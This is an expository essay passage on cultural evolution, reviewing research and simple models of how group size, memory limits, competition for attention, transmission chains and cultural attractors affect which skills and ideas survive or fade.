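Laboratory experiments have mostly supported Henrich. Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, put students into groups of two, four, eight or 16. The 366 participants, all men, had 15 rounds to make a virtual arrowhead or fishing net, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They first saw a demonstration of how to make each tool, and could later learn from other members of their group. Larger groups' tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and larger groups more often kept both kinds in use. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) found a similar result with chains of people who learned to edit images or tie knots. In 2020, Derex and Mesoudi listed five experiments from four research teams in which larger groups did better.

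Two papers challenge these results. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from the arrowhead and fishing-net experiment and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had people build paper planes after watching one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations only when each person watched just one.

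Derex and Mesoudi object that the paper-plane experiment did not test Henrich's model, in which learners choose whom to copy. Participants with several predecessors had to watch each of them for a minute and a half, in random order. Larger groups did produce better planes to learn from, but participants could not spend all their time on the best one. The same objection applies to some of the favourable experiments, where participants could combine techniques from several people, which Henrich's learners never do.

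In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) challenge the assumption that everybody copies the best person. Henrich had called this assumption conservative, because if skills decline even when learners always find the expert, they will also decline when learners choose less well. But Vaesen's simulations suggest that the link between skills and group size depends on this assumption. Larger groups had no advantage when learners copied the majority or only a parent, and size mattered only within a certain range when they copied at random. Vaesen and colleagues argue that parents are the main teachers in most small-scale societies, and that a shrinking population could make up for the loss of its experts by practising more.

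They also dispute that the Tasmanians lost their most complex skills. In their view, bone points are the only kind of artefact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. The Tasmanians who no longer made bone points still wove baskets and built bark canoes, both of which are harder to learn. If difficulty determined which skills disappeared, basket weaving should have disappeared before bone points did.

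Evidence from other societies is divided. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits, such as a risky environment. Two of the eight showed an effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), co-written by one of the critics, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex tools.

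Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that other models, some of which include copying the majority, reach similar conclusions without the disputed assumptions. They also interpret the fieldwork differently. Children may start by learning from their parents, but they later switch to learning from more successful people if they see any, especially for skills in which people differ widely. Among the Aka, foragers in Central Africa, people learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

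The reply also suggests that the field studies were negative because they used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A village of 200 that trades and intermarries with its neighbours may share information with thousands of people. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers seldom know how much contact past societies had.

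Much of the disagreement is about whom people copy. A larger group gives learners a better expert to learn from if they can recognise and reach the best performer, but otherwise additional members may add little. The experiments make this mechanism plausible, but they do not establish that it operated in Tasmania. Henrich and colleagues do not address the bone points in their short reply, and a loss of easy tools while difficult ones survived fits the original explanation poorly.

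### When newcomers outnumber the experienced

A group can also lose a behaviour because the members that have it disappear before they have taught enough newcomers. Norwegian spring-spawning herring spend the winter in the north of Norway, and for about a hundred years they migrated up to 1,300 km to spawn off Møre on the west coast. Young herring learn the route by swimming with older fish that have made the trip before. FiskerForum reports that the stock moved its spawning in 2021 to the waters off Lofoten, close to where it spends the winter, and has spawned there since.

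In *Herring spawned poleward following fishery-induced collective memory loss*, Slotte, Salthaug and colleagues (2025) investigated the northward shift in spawning using data from 1988 to 2024, including catches, research cruises, biological samples and tagging experiments. Between 2017 and 2022, fishing fleets overfished the stock and caught mainly older herring. At the same time, an unusually large generation from 2016 reached maturity. Slotte and colleagues conclude that too few experienced fish probably remained to lead so many young ones south.

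Other causes are possible. The researchers first suspected that warming had made the southern waters unsuitable for young herring, according to Nautilus' *How These Fish Lost Their Memory*. They later concluded that climate change had contributed as one of the reasons old and young fish spent less time in the same places. A lack of energy does not explain the shift, since the herring had ample reserves for the traditional journey in simulations by the Institute of Marine Research in Norway. But the study follows one stock through one change, so it cannot show whether the old route would have survived the same fishing if the 2016 generation had been smaller.

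The herring resemble the earlier model in which learners need repeated exposure, so even an old custom collapses once too few carriers are left. If the fish had copied each other at random, the few remaining experienced fish would have had at least some followers. Instead, a minority of the older survivors joined the young fish and spawned in the north. They had made the journey to Møre in earlier years and may still have known the way, so counting the fish that remembered the old route would have made it seem more likely to survive than it was.

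## What does a limited memory keep, and what does it drop?

The older herring that joined the young fish in the north may still have known the way to Møre. Many models of cultural transmission cannot represent an individual that knows one thing and does another, because they make one of two extreme assumptions about memory. In some, an individual can hold only one variant at a time, so learning a new one erases the old. In others, individuals keep everything they learn until they die.

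Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025) make the second assumption in *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process, and the number of cultural traits*. In their model, people invent new skills at a steady rate and occasionally learn everything that a random member of the group knows. When someone dies, a newborn who knows nothing takes their place.

In one of their simulations, 100 people have an average of 1.3 lessons each per lifetime, and about one in ten invents a skill. The group's stock of skills grows by roughly two per lifetime, but about every 85 lifetimes nearly the whole stock disappears at once. Nobody ever forgets just one skill, so skills that come together in one person stay together, and the group loses them together. The formula for chance losses in the previous section also gives 85 lifetimes for a group of this size with *R* = 1.3.

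Wakano and colleagues call the assumption somewhat artificial, although it may suit traditional crafts that apprentices learn as a whole. If people could also forget single skills, a group could lose some and keep the rest, and which ones it lost would depend on how memory works.

### Why rare variants go first

Suppose that a programmer works with one random colleague a day and remembers only how the last *k* colleagues tested their software. If a share *f* of the office uses a certain method, the programmer remembers at least one example of it with probability

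1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Share of colleagues who use the method | Chance of remembering it from the last 5 encounters | Chance of remembering it from the last 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | almost 100% |

Shortening memory from 50 encounters to five has little effect on how many programmers remember a method that half the office uses. But if only 5% of the office uses a method, three quarters of the programmers who would have remembered it no longer do.

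Copying a random remembered encounter leaves the rare method's average share at 5%, as with Henrich's spears, but a short memory increases the risk of losing the method by chance. Suppose ten of these programmers leave to start their own company. If each remembers five encounters, they take 50 examples with them, and the chance that none of these shows the rare method is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If each remembers 50 encounters, the chance is less than one in a hundred billion.

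Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019) measured how memory affects variety in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants*. In their smallest simulated groups, eight agents each start with a different variant. They meet in pairs, show each other one variant from memory, and remember both variants. After seven rounds, every agent has met every other. In 2% of cases, an agent ignores its memory and produces one of the eight original variants at random.

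The researchers expressed variety in bits. Eight equally common variants give 3 bits, and complete agreement gives 0. They then limited how many past rounds the agents could draw on:

| Memory | Average variety | Equivalent number of equally common variants |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.935 bits | 3.8 |
| Last 5 rounds | 1.920 bits | 3.8 |
| Last 3 rounds | 1.834 bits | 3.6 |
| Last round only | 1.675 bits | 3.2 |

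Limiting memory to five rounds has almost no effect, probably because the limit only begins to matter near the end of a seven-round simulation. Even the strictest limit affects variety less than the agents' preferences do. Across the same simulations, variety averaged 2.451 bits when agents were indifferent to quality and 1.020 bits when they strongly preferred good variants.

Shorter memories also increased the share of high-quality variants in use, as long as agents had some preference for quality. An agent with a long memory can bring back a variant, including a poor one, that nobody has produced for several rounds. With short memories, a variant that goes unused for a round or two is forgotten, so the group settles on one variant sooner and loses most of the others. The surviving variant is more likely to be a good one if the group's members can recognise quality, and is otherwise determined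 by chance.

Real people may have short memories in this sense. The simulation builds on an experiment in which groups of eight played a drawing game like Pictionary. According to Segovia Martín and colleagues, players mostly reused drawings they had seen or made in the last couple of games. They tended to keep their own drawing of a given thing until they saw a better one.

### Forgetting what nobody uses

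A memory that holds only the most recent encounters drops the oldest ones, even if they are useful. *Social learning and memory* (Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler, 2023) instead models individuals who are more likely to forget what they seldom use. The simulation has 200 individuals in an environment that switches at random between two states, such as wet and dry. Each variant has a benefit between 0 and 1 in one state and is nearly useless in the other.

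An individual's repertoire is the set of variants it remembers. At each time step, every individual does the following:

1. It picks a variant from its repertoire, with a probability proportional to the variant's benefit in the current state.
2. It uses that variant with a probability equal to the benefit. If the benefit is 0.9, for example, it goes ahead nine times out of ten.
3. If it decides against the variant, it looks for another. It either copies something that another individual used in the previous step, favouring variants that brought high benefits, or invents a variant with a random benefit. It uses this variant and adds it to the repertoire.
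4. With some probability, it forgets one variant other than the one it has just used.

When an individual forgets a variant, the chance that it forgets a particular one is proportional to *A* − *n*, where *n* is the number of times it has used that variant and *A* is the total number of uses of all the variants it could forget. If it could forget three variants, with 1, 4 and 15 past uses, *A* is 20 and their chances of being forgotten are 47.5%, 40% and 12.5%. Frequent use offers less protection in a large repertoire, where even a common variant may account for only a tenth of all past uses. Such a variant is only about 10% less likely to be forgotten than one with hardly any.

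One individual also dies and another reproduces at each step, so individuals live for 200 steps on average. A newborn inherits its parent's whole repertoire, along with the parent's tendencies to copy and to forget, which occasionally mutate. Individuals with higher benefits are more likely to reproduce, so natural selection can adjust both tendencies over the 500 generations of a simulation.

Ammar and colleagues compared three kinds of memory. Individuals who could remember only one variant did well while the environment was stable, but their benefits collapsed whenever it changed. Copying didn't help at first because everyone else's behaviour was out of date too, so someone had to invent a new solution.

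Individuals who never forgot filled their repertoires to the limit of 500 variants early in the simulation. They had something suitable for either state, so a change of state did them no harm. But their average benefit was low because they chose among many mediocre variants. For example, an individual that remembers one perfect variant and nine with a benefit of 0.5 picks the perfect one only 18% of the time. If it forgets eight of the mediocre ones, this rises to 67%.

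The individuals who could forget had consistently high benefits, which dropped only slightly after the environment changed. When it changed ten times per lifetime, they remembered about 60 variants on average, nearly all of them good in one of the environment's two states. In principle, they needed only two variants, one for each state, but the extra variants protected them against forgetting their only good one by chance.

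How well the group remembered what to do in the other state depended on how often that state returned. Ammar and colleagues counted the individuals who still carried a suitable variant just before each change:

| Average time between changes | Carriers of a variant for the other state, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 50 lifetimes | 0 |
| 5 lifetimes | 0.45 |
| 1 lifetime | 3.2 |
| Half a lifetime | 6.2 |
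| A tenth of a lifetime | 128 |
| A twentieth of a lifetime | 164 |

Between the fourth and fifth rows, individuals begin to live through many changes themselves. Natural selection then favours less forgetting, and most of the group keeps variants for both states. When changes are a lifetime apart, about three individuals in 200 still know what to do in the old conditions. That can be enough, since the others copy them as soon as those conditions return. Before then, someone who observed only the group's behaviour would conclude that the knowledge was lost.

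The pattern hardly changed when individuals forgot variants at random or copied without regard to benefit. But it does depend on old conditions coming back, because remembering how to live in the dry state would bring no benefit if that state never returned. Individuals in the model also always know which state they are in, so they never use a dry-season technique in the rain by mistake.

In the table's middle rows, knowledge survives partly because parents pass it on. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning*, by the same three researchers, compares newborns who start with a parent's repertoire with newborns who know nothing. Without learning from parents, a group forgets how to deal with the other state by the time the last individual who lived through it dies. With such learning, parents can pass on techniques that neither they nor their children have ever needed.

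When changes came more often than about twice per lifetime, learning from parents made individuals slightly worse off. They experienced both states anyway, and the inherited variants added to the number they had to choose among. Better judgement reduced this disadvantage, because an individual that nearly always picks the best variant it remembers loses little by remembering many poor ones.

The kind of clutter also mattered, because mediocre inventions did more damage than useless ones. In one version of the model, 95% of inventions had a benefit of at most 0.8, and in another, 95% had a benefit close to zero. Excellent inventions were equally rare in both. Individuals almost never picked a useless variant from memory, but they often picked a fairly good one and so passed over something better.

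When a single variant could work well in both states, a large memory no longer helped. Individuals then remembered fewer than two variants on average, and inheriting a parent's repertoire made little difference.

### Competition for attention

In the models described so far, individuals forget at a rate that doesn't depend on what others are saying. But on social media, one person's post pushes another's off the screen. In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (2012), Lilian Weng and colleagues modelled this process for memes, meaning content such as hashtags that people copy from one another. Users in the model receive posts from the people they follow and keep each post for a limited time. They repost some of what they have received and sometimes start a new meme. According to the review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), competition is stronger when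 users keep posts for less time, because each user can pay attention to fewer memes.

In the simulations, a few memes reached a huge audience while most soon vanished, even though all were equally appealing. *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), Indiana University's account of the research, reports that the team compared the model with 120 million retweets by 12.5 million Twitter users. The model matched the data only when it included both the limit on attention and the structure of the network. Differences in content may still matter, but they are not needed to explain why popularity is so uneven.

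Gleeson, Ward and colleagues (2013) simplified the model enough to solve it mathematically in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity*. Each user has a screen with room for one meme. When a user posts, the meme on their screen replaces whatever was on the screens of their followers. Suppose that everyone has *z* followers and follows *z* others, and that two memes start out on a few screens while all the rest are empty. If *x* and *y* are the shares of screens that show each meme, the first one changes at the rate

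d*x*/d*t* = *z* *x* (1 − *x*) − *z* *y* *x*.

The first term has the same form as the copying term in the office equation. The second term replaces the forgetting rate *m* with *z* × *y*, so users forget one meme as fast as the other replaces it. While most screens are empty, both memes grow exponentially. Once every screen is full, *x* + *y* equals 1, the two terms cancel, and growth stops. After that, only drift changes the shares, until one meme fills every screen.

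The same balance arises when thousands of memes compete. A meme on one screen produces *z* copies of itself per unit of time, and each copy is replaced at the same rate. The ratio *b*/*m* is therefore exactly 1, the threshold between spreading and dying out. If users occasionally invent new memes, the ratio drops slightly below 1, and every meme eventually disappears.

At the threshold, luck produces very large differences in popularity. When new memes are rare and users have similar numbers of followers, the share of memes that reach at least *n* posts falls in proportion to 1/√*n*. Of every 100 memes that reach 100 posts, about ten reach 10,000 and one reaches a million. A long-lived hashtag may therefore have lasted through luck alone.

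Giving users a longer memory does not change this balance. In *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena*, Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2016) modelled users who could look back through older posts before choosing one to share. The model could then reproduce how the popularity of real hashtags developed over time, but competition still kept the memes at the threshold. The testing shortcut in the office benefited from a longer memory because it had no rivals, but when memes compete for limited attention, a longer memory helps all of them.

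### Conversation and records

People often look something up long after they have stopped talking about it. Candia and Uzzi (2020), in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists communities*, use a model with two stores. Communicative memory consists of what people keep alive by talking about it, and cultural memory of what they consult in physical records. Three rates govern how attention moves through them:

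- *p* is the rate at which attention in conversation fades away for good.
- *r* is the rate at which it moves from conversation to records.
- *q* is the rate at which attention to the records fades.

If *u* is the attention that a work receives through conversation and *v* the attention it receives through records, then

d*u*/d*t* = −(*p* + *r*) *u* and d*v*/d*t* = *r* *u* − *q* *v*.

All attention starts in conversation. A share *r*/(*p* + *r*) of it eventually moves to records, and the rest disappears without reaching them. As an illustration, let *p* be 0.75 a year, *r* 0.05 and *q* 0.1. Then only 6% of the attention moves to records, but after four years this small part is larger than what remains in conversation:

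| Years since release | Attention through conversation | Attention through records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of the initial attention. If nobody kept records (*r* = 0), only 0.06% would be left after ten years. An observer who saw only the first year would expect the work to be forgotten far sooner than it is.

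The average time for which a unit of attention lasts is

1/(*p* + *r*) + [*r*/(*p* + *r*)] × 1/*q*.

The first part is the time in conversation. The second is the chance of reaching the records multiplied by the time spent there. With the rates above, the total is 1.9 years. Halving *q* makes attention to records last twice as long and raises the total to 2.5 years. Halving *p* raises it to 3.5 years, because a longer conversation also gives people more time to write things down, which almost doubles the share that reaches the records. In this example, keeping people talking about a work prolongs attention to it more than improving the archive does.

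Candia and Uzzi fitted the model to citations of 485,105 physics papers and about 1.7 million US patents. They compared works that already had similar numbers of citations, because popularity itself attracts attention. Records overtook conversation as the main source of attention after about nine years for papers and five for patents.

Attention to newer papers and patents faded faster than attention to older ones had. The number of publications grew over the same decades, which fits the idea that new work crowds out the old. The link between this growth and faster fading held when Candia and Uzzi controlled for differences between fields and for changes that affected all fields in the same year. For physics papers, however, controlling for those yearly changes reduced the link's estimated strength by about three quarters, so much of the apparent crowding effect may reflect other things that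 changed over the same period.

The most-cited 15% of works were remembered for longer. They faded from conversation and from records at about the same rates as other works, but attention to them moved into the records faster. Candia and Uzzi conclude that physicists and inventors select what is worth remembering. But part of the difference may come from how Candia and Uzzi defined the top group. They chose the papers with the most citations eight to ten years after publication, when records take over from conversation, so papers that had moved into the records were more likely to qualify.

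Citations also measure how much people use a work, not whether it still exists. Candia and Uzzi compare forgotten works to library books in a basement that nobody borrows but that are still in the catalogue. A change in the field could make such a work relevant again. The model's equations include no flow from records back to conversation, so they cannot describe what happens when someone rediscovers a work and starts talking about it.

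## What happens to a behaviour's content as it passes along a chain of learners?

Researchers can keep citing a paper while getting its findings slightly wrong. Such errors wouldn't show up in a citation count, or in a model in which a person either has a variant or doesn't. Psychologists track changes in content using transmission chains, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced.

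The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the method of serial reproduction in *Experiments on Remembering*, a chapter of his book *Remembering* (1932). One person reads a story or looks at a drawing and later reproduces it from memory, the next person works from that reproduction, and so on. People in Britain who retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, turned canoes into boats and seal hunting into fishing. According to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, in the documentation for the experiment software Dallinger, participants' memories took on features of their own culture.

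Bartlett had little control over his materials, as *How memory biases affect information transmission* points out, so it is hard to say exactly what caused the changes. In the *Bartlett revisited* experiment, people instead studied a list of related words, then either recalled it several times themselves or passed their recollections down a chain. The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled the list repeatedly, but fell sharply along a chain. The number of related words that had not been on the list, such as "sleep" for a list containing "bed" and "tired", held steady in both cases. These words therefore made up a growing share of what people passed on.

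A word from the original list reaches the tenth person only if all nine earlier people remembered it, or if someone happened to guess it. A word that wasn't on the list but fits its theme can disappear and return later, because anyone who reads a list about sleep may think of it.

Chains distort some content more than others. The vanishing hitchhiker, a familiar urban myth, survived five retellings better than "The War of the Ghosts" did, though not perfectly. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett never held that remembering is always inaccurate. Some of his examples may also have been atypical. In one well-known series, a drawing gradually turned into an ordinary face, but later attempts to replicate this found no consistent change in that direction.

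### Why a chain ends at the prior

In the iterated learning model, introduced by the linguist Simon Kirby, each person learns from someone who learned the same thing in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed this model in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They proved that, under certain conditions, where a chain ends depends only on the learners' prior, which is what they expect before seeing any evidence.

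Let *h* be a belief, such as a rule about when to run the quick tests, and let *d* be the examples that a learner sees. *P*(*h*) is the prior probability of the belief, and *P*(*d*|*h*) is the probability that someone who holds it would produce those examples. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable the belief is given the examples:

*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*).

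*P*(*d*) is the average of *P*(*d*|*h*) over all beliefs, weighted by the prior. The learner then draws one belief at random, with each belief's chance given by *P*(*h*|*d*). If one belief has a probability of 70% and another 30%, the learner adopts the first seven times out of ten. In experiments, people often choose in roughly this way, which psychologists call probability matching. Finally, the learner produces new examples for the next learner.

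To see why the prior is the end point, suppose that at some stage the chance that a learner holds each belief is already equal to its prior probability. That learner produces the examples *d* with probability *P*(*d*). The next learner therefore adopts *h* with probability

Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) × *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*) × *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*),

where Σ means adding up over all possible sets of examples. The first step replaces *P*(*h*|*d*) using Bayes' rule, and *P*(*d*) cancels. In the second, the probabilities of everything that a believer in *h* might produce add up to 1. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there.

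The chain reaches the same distribution of beliefs from any starting point, as long as every belief can eventually lead to every other. The influence of the original content fades because that content enters the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner.

The condition fails if different beliefs never produce the same behaviour and nobody makes mistakes. Each learner can then always tell which belief the previous one held, so that belief is passed on unchanged forever. In most other cases, some examples are ambiguous or wrong, and whenever a learner sees one, their prior may determine which belief they adopt.

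Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate. It covers anything that makes one belief easier to adopt than another, including knowledge of other subjects and limits on working memory. They assume that all learners share the same prior and know how beliefs give rise to examples. In a very large population where each newcomer learns from one random member, the share of people who hold each belief also approaches its prior probability. If newcomers combine examples from several people, the shares no longer match the prior exactly.

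In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) tested the prediction with chains of people who learned how one quantity depends on another. The chains converged on a relationship people found natural, typically a straight line on which both quantities rise together, even when the first person had learned a quite different one.

### How memory affects the speed

Suppose that each programmer on a project learns from the previous one how often to use the quick tests. If the previous programmer uses them for a share *θ* of changes, a newcomer who watches *n* changes sees them on average *n* × *θ* times. The newcomer starts with a uniform prior, which means that every share between 0% and 100% seems equally likely. After seeing the quick tests *k* times in *n* changes, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of

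(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the estimate that the newcomer would get by adding two imaginary changes to the real ones, one with quick tests and one without. Because *k* is *nθ* on average, the distance from one half changes as follows:

(*nθ* + 1) / (*n* + 2) − ½ = [*n* / (*n* + 2)] × (*θ* − ½).

A fraction *n*/(*n* + 2) of the initial deviation therefore survives each step, and after *t* steps the surviving fraction is [*n*/(*n* + 2)]ᵗ. If the first programmer used the quick tests for 90% of changes, the results are:

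| Changes each learner sees | Deviation left after one step | Deviation left after ten steps | Average use of quick tests after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 16% | 56% |
| 100 | 98% | 82% | 83% |

All three chains move towards 50%, and a better memory only slows them down. With two observations per learner, the distance from 50% halves in one step. With ten, halving it takes about four steps, and with 100, about 35.

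The 50% is an average over many chains. A programmer late in any one chain is as likely to use the quick tests for 5% of changes as for 50% or 95%, because the uniform prior gives every share equal probability. Nobody could tell from the late programmers' behaviour whether the first one had used the quick tests for 90% of changes or for 10%.

### When learners pick the most probable belief

The outcome changes if learners always adopt the belief they find most probable, instead of drawing one at random. In the example with a uniform prior, the most probable share is the one the newcomer saw, *k*/*n*. Nothing then pulls the estimate towards the middle, so the share changes only by drift, as with the two kinds of spear. The starting point therefore affects the outcome. Of the chains that start at 90%, nine in ten end with everyone using the quick tests all the time, and one in ten end with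 nobody using them.

With other priors, such learners can exaggerate a slight preference. Griffiths and Kalish analysed a choice between two languages that agree about some objects and not about others. Their formulas also fit a choice between two versions of the testing shortcut. The simple version is to always run the quick tests, while the full version makes an exception for the configuration file. Suppose that

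- learners give the simple version a prior probability of 60%;
- one change in ten touches the configuration file;
- programmers act against their own rule 5% of the time;
- each learner watches the previous programmer make a single change.

If learners draw their beliefs at random, the chain ends with a 60% chance of the simple version and a 40% chance of the full one, as the theorem requires. If they choose the more probable version, the chance of the simple one rises to 99.5%, because nine out of ten changes give no evidence about the exception, and every learner who sees one of those chooses the simple version. The result is the same whether the prior probability of the simple version is 55% or 90%, because a learner who always picks the more probable version ignores how much more probable it is.

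For learners of this kind, memory affects where the chain ends up as well as how quickly it gets there. If each learner watches 20 changes, most see at least one that involves the configuration file, and the full version's long-run share increases from 0.5% to about 9%. For learners who draw at random, the share is 40% in both cases.

### When a chain keeps or gains knowledge

The learners in the theorem know only what their predecessor did, whereas a programmer can also run the tests and see the results. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, asked when knowledge accumulates over generations in such a chain. "Ratchet" refers to progress that does not slip back.

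A small extension of the uniform-prior example shows that checking the facts is not enough. Suppose that the quick tests really catch 90% of mistakes. Each programmer learns about this from *n* cases that the previous programmer describes, which reflect that programmer's belief, and from *m* cases of their own. If the newcomer gives both kinds of case the same weight, the average belief settles at

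(0.9*m* + 1) / (*m* + 2).

When each programmer sees ten cases of their own, programmers end up believing that the tests catch 83% of mistakes. The facts are no longer lost along the chain, but someone who had seen ten cases and never spoken to a colleague would also believe 83% on average. After a hundred programmers have seen a thousand real cases between them, the last one knows no more than a beginner working alone. Remembering more of the predecessor's examples does not help either, because *n* has dropped out of the formula.

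If each programmer passes on a running total of real cases, the tenth in the chain has a record of 100 cases and estimates 89% on average. The estimate keeps approaching 90% as the total grows. The total is only two numbers, the cases and the successes, so it takes up less room than ten described examples. Passing it on works because the next programmer can see how much evidence is behind the estimate.

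In *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Bryson (2010) reports that Beppu and Griffiths concluded that a cultural ratchet requires people to communicate beliefs about hypotheses. Bryson agrees that this speeds up accumulation but denies that it is necessary. If it were, she argues, nobody could explain how people acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs. Henrich's model supports her on this point. His learners never explain anything, but a large enough group improves because newcomers copy its best performer. The learners in the programming example cannot choose whom to copy, since each has only one predecessor.

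Content can also survive a chain because it has a structure that learners can work out from a few examples. Suppose a language has names for 16 pictures, which combine four shapes with four colours, and each learner sees the names of eight pictures chosen at random. If the names are unrelated, each learner has to make up new names for the eight pictures it didn't see, and only about 0.1% of the original names are left after ten learners. If each name consists of a colour word and a shape word, any particular word has only a 4% chance of not appearing in the sample. The learner can then name 92% of the pictures correctly, and about two thirds of the colour and shape words survive ten learners.

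*Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith) describes rules for combining words as an adaptation of language to a narrow bottleneck, the small sample from which each learner has to acquire it.

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, found that invented words for moving coloured shapes changed as they passed along chains of learners. Each participant studied about half of the words and then named all the moving shapes, and the next participant learned from those answers. At first, the languages became easier to learn mainly because they used the same word for many different things. When the researchers removed such duplicates before passing a language on, the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement, although nobody had set out to design this system.

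The bottleneck can't produce structure unless learners are inclined to look for it. In the example with 16 pictures, a learner who invents a random name for each missing picture replaces one unsystematic language with another. Griffiths and Kalish showed something similar in a simulation with four systematic languages and 256 arbitrary ones. When learners drew their beliefs at random, systematic languages were common if they had half the prior probability and rare if they had 1%, regardless of the number of examples per learner. The number of examples did matter when learners chose the most probable language, systematic languages had half the prior probability, and learners heard the wrong word 5% of the time. With one or two examples each, learners always chose a systematic language. With three or more, they sometimes chose an arbitrary one, because the evidence could outweigh the prior.

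Like an arbitrary name, the exception in the testing shortcut is hard to pass on because nothing else in the rule suggests it. If the note includes the fact that every module reads the configuration file, a programmer who forgets the exception can work it out again.

### Do people copy traditions or rebuild them?

Some traditions stay recognisable for centuries, although people often copy them inaccurately. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 1996 that this stability comes from similarities between people's minds rather than from accurate copying. When people rebuild a story or technique from incomplete evidence, those similarities lead them to similar results. Sperber calls the forms on which they converge cultural attractors.

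*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a student taking notes in a lecture. When the lecturer misspells a word, the student writes it down correctly. If people only copied, the mistake would pass to everyone who later used the notes. The student can correct it because they already know the word, so the correct spelling is passed on despite the lecturer's mistake.

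Children learn the meaning of "red" in a similar way. They hear the word used for many shades, but their colour vision makes one stand out as typical, and that shade is much the same for everybody. Human vision doesn't make one shade of indigo stand out like this, and speakers disagree more about what "indigo" means unless a well-known object, such as indigo-dyed cloth, provides a common standard.

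*On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) argues that traditions don't need attractors to survive, even if individuals copy badly. Suppose there are two variants and a learner mistakes one for the other 20% of the time. If everyone copies one random person, the group keeps only 60% of its deviation from an even split in each round. After ten rounds, 0.6% of the deviation is left, and the original custom has effectively disappeared. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts the variant that seems most common, the error rate in a group where everyone has the same variant falls to about 2%. The group then settles at roughly 97% using the original variant.

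The argument is sound if learners consult enough people. Near an even split, following the apparent majority multiplies the group's deviation from 50% by (1 − 2*u*) × *c*, where *u* is the error rate and *c* depends on the number of people consulted (1.5 for three people, 1.9 for five and 2.7 for eleven). The custom lasts only if this product is above 1. With an error rate of 20%, five people are enough, and the custom settles at about 85%. With an error rate of 30%, learners need eleven. In the illustration at the beginning, consulting three people raised a learner's accuracy from 70% to 78%, but three are too few to maintain the custom. The share of carriers would fall to 67% in the next round, then to 60%, and eventually to half.

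Real learners may not consult others that much. Acerbi, in *Unxeroxing culture*, cites a review of experiments in which participants could use information from other people. They underused it about ten times as often as they used the right amount or too much. Acerbi accepts that the design of particular experiments may explain some of this, but doubts that people are avid copiers by default.

Henrich and Boyd also asked what happens when attractors and selective copying act together. In one of their examples, people may think of the moon as a conscious being or as a big rock. Ideas in between, such as a moon that is conscious only on certain days, are hard to hold on to, so learners shift towards one of the two. People who lean towards the rock idea are slightly more likely to serve as examples for others, perhaps because they are more successful. In a simulation with 200 people, learners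 moved halfway to the nearer attractor in each round, and the rock idea's advantage was at most 5%.

Within five rounds, the attractors had removed 97% of the initial distance, and nearly everyone held one of the two simple views. From then on, only the small advantage mattered. The rock view took more than 50 rounds to grow from 40% to 90%, but eventually everyone held it. Henrich and Boyd concluded that strong attractors make culture behave as if it consisted of separate units that people copy, and that selective copying then determines which one wins.

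Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, object that this conclusion depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In the simulation, someone who learns from a firm believer that the moon is a rock never comes to believe that it is conscious. Suppose instead that this happens 4% of the time, and the reverse 1% of the time. Without selective copying, 20% of the group would believe in the long run that the moon is a rock. With the 5% copying advantage, 43% would, compared with 100% if nobody ever switched. Attraction and selective copying therefore both affect the result, as Claidière and Sperber argue, and even rare switches are enough to overturn the original conclusion.

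Claidière and colleagues illustrate how a variant can become more common than its rival without being better at reproducing itself. English speakers who borrowed the Latin word "data" pronounced it "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In the example, every use of either pronunciation leads to five later uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If almost everyone says "dar-ta" at first, the group settles at 86% "day-ta". If people only copied, the two pronunciations would keep their original shares, apart from drift. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the mechanism could work.

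### How to tell copying from rebuilding

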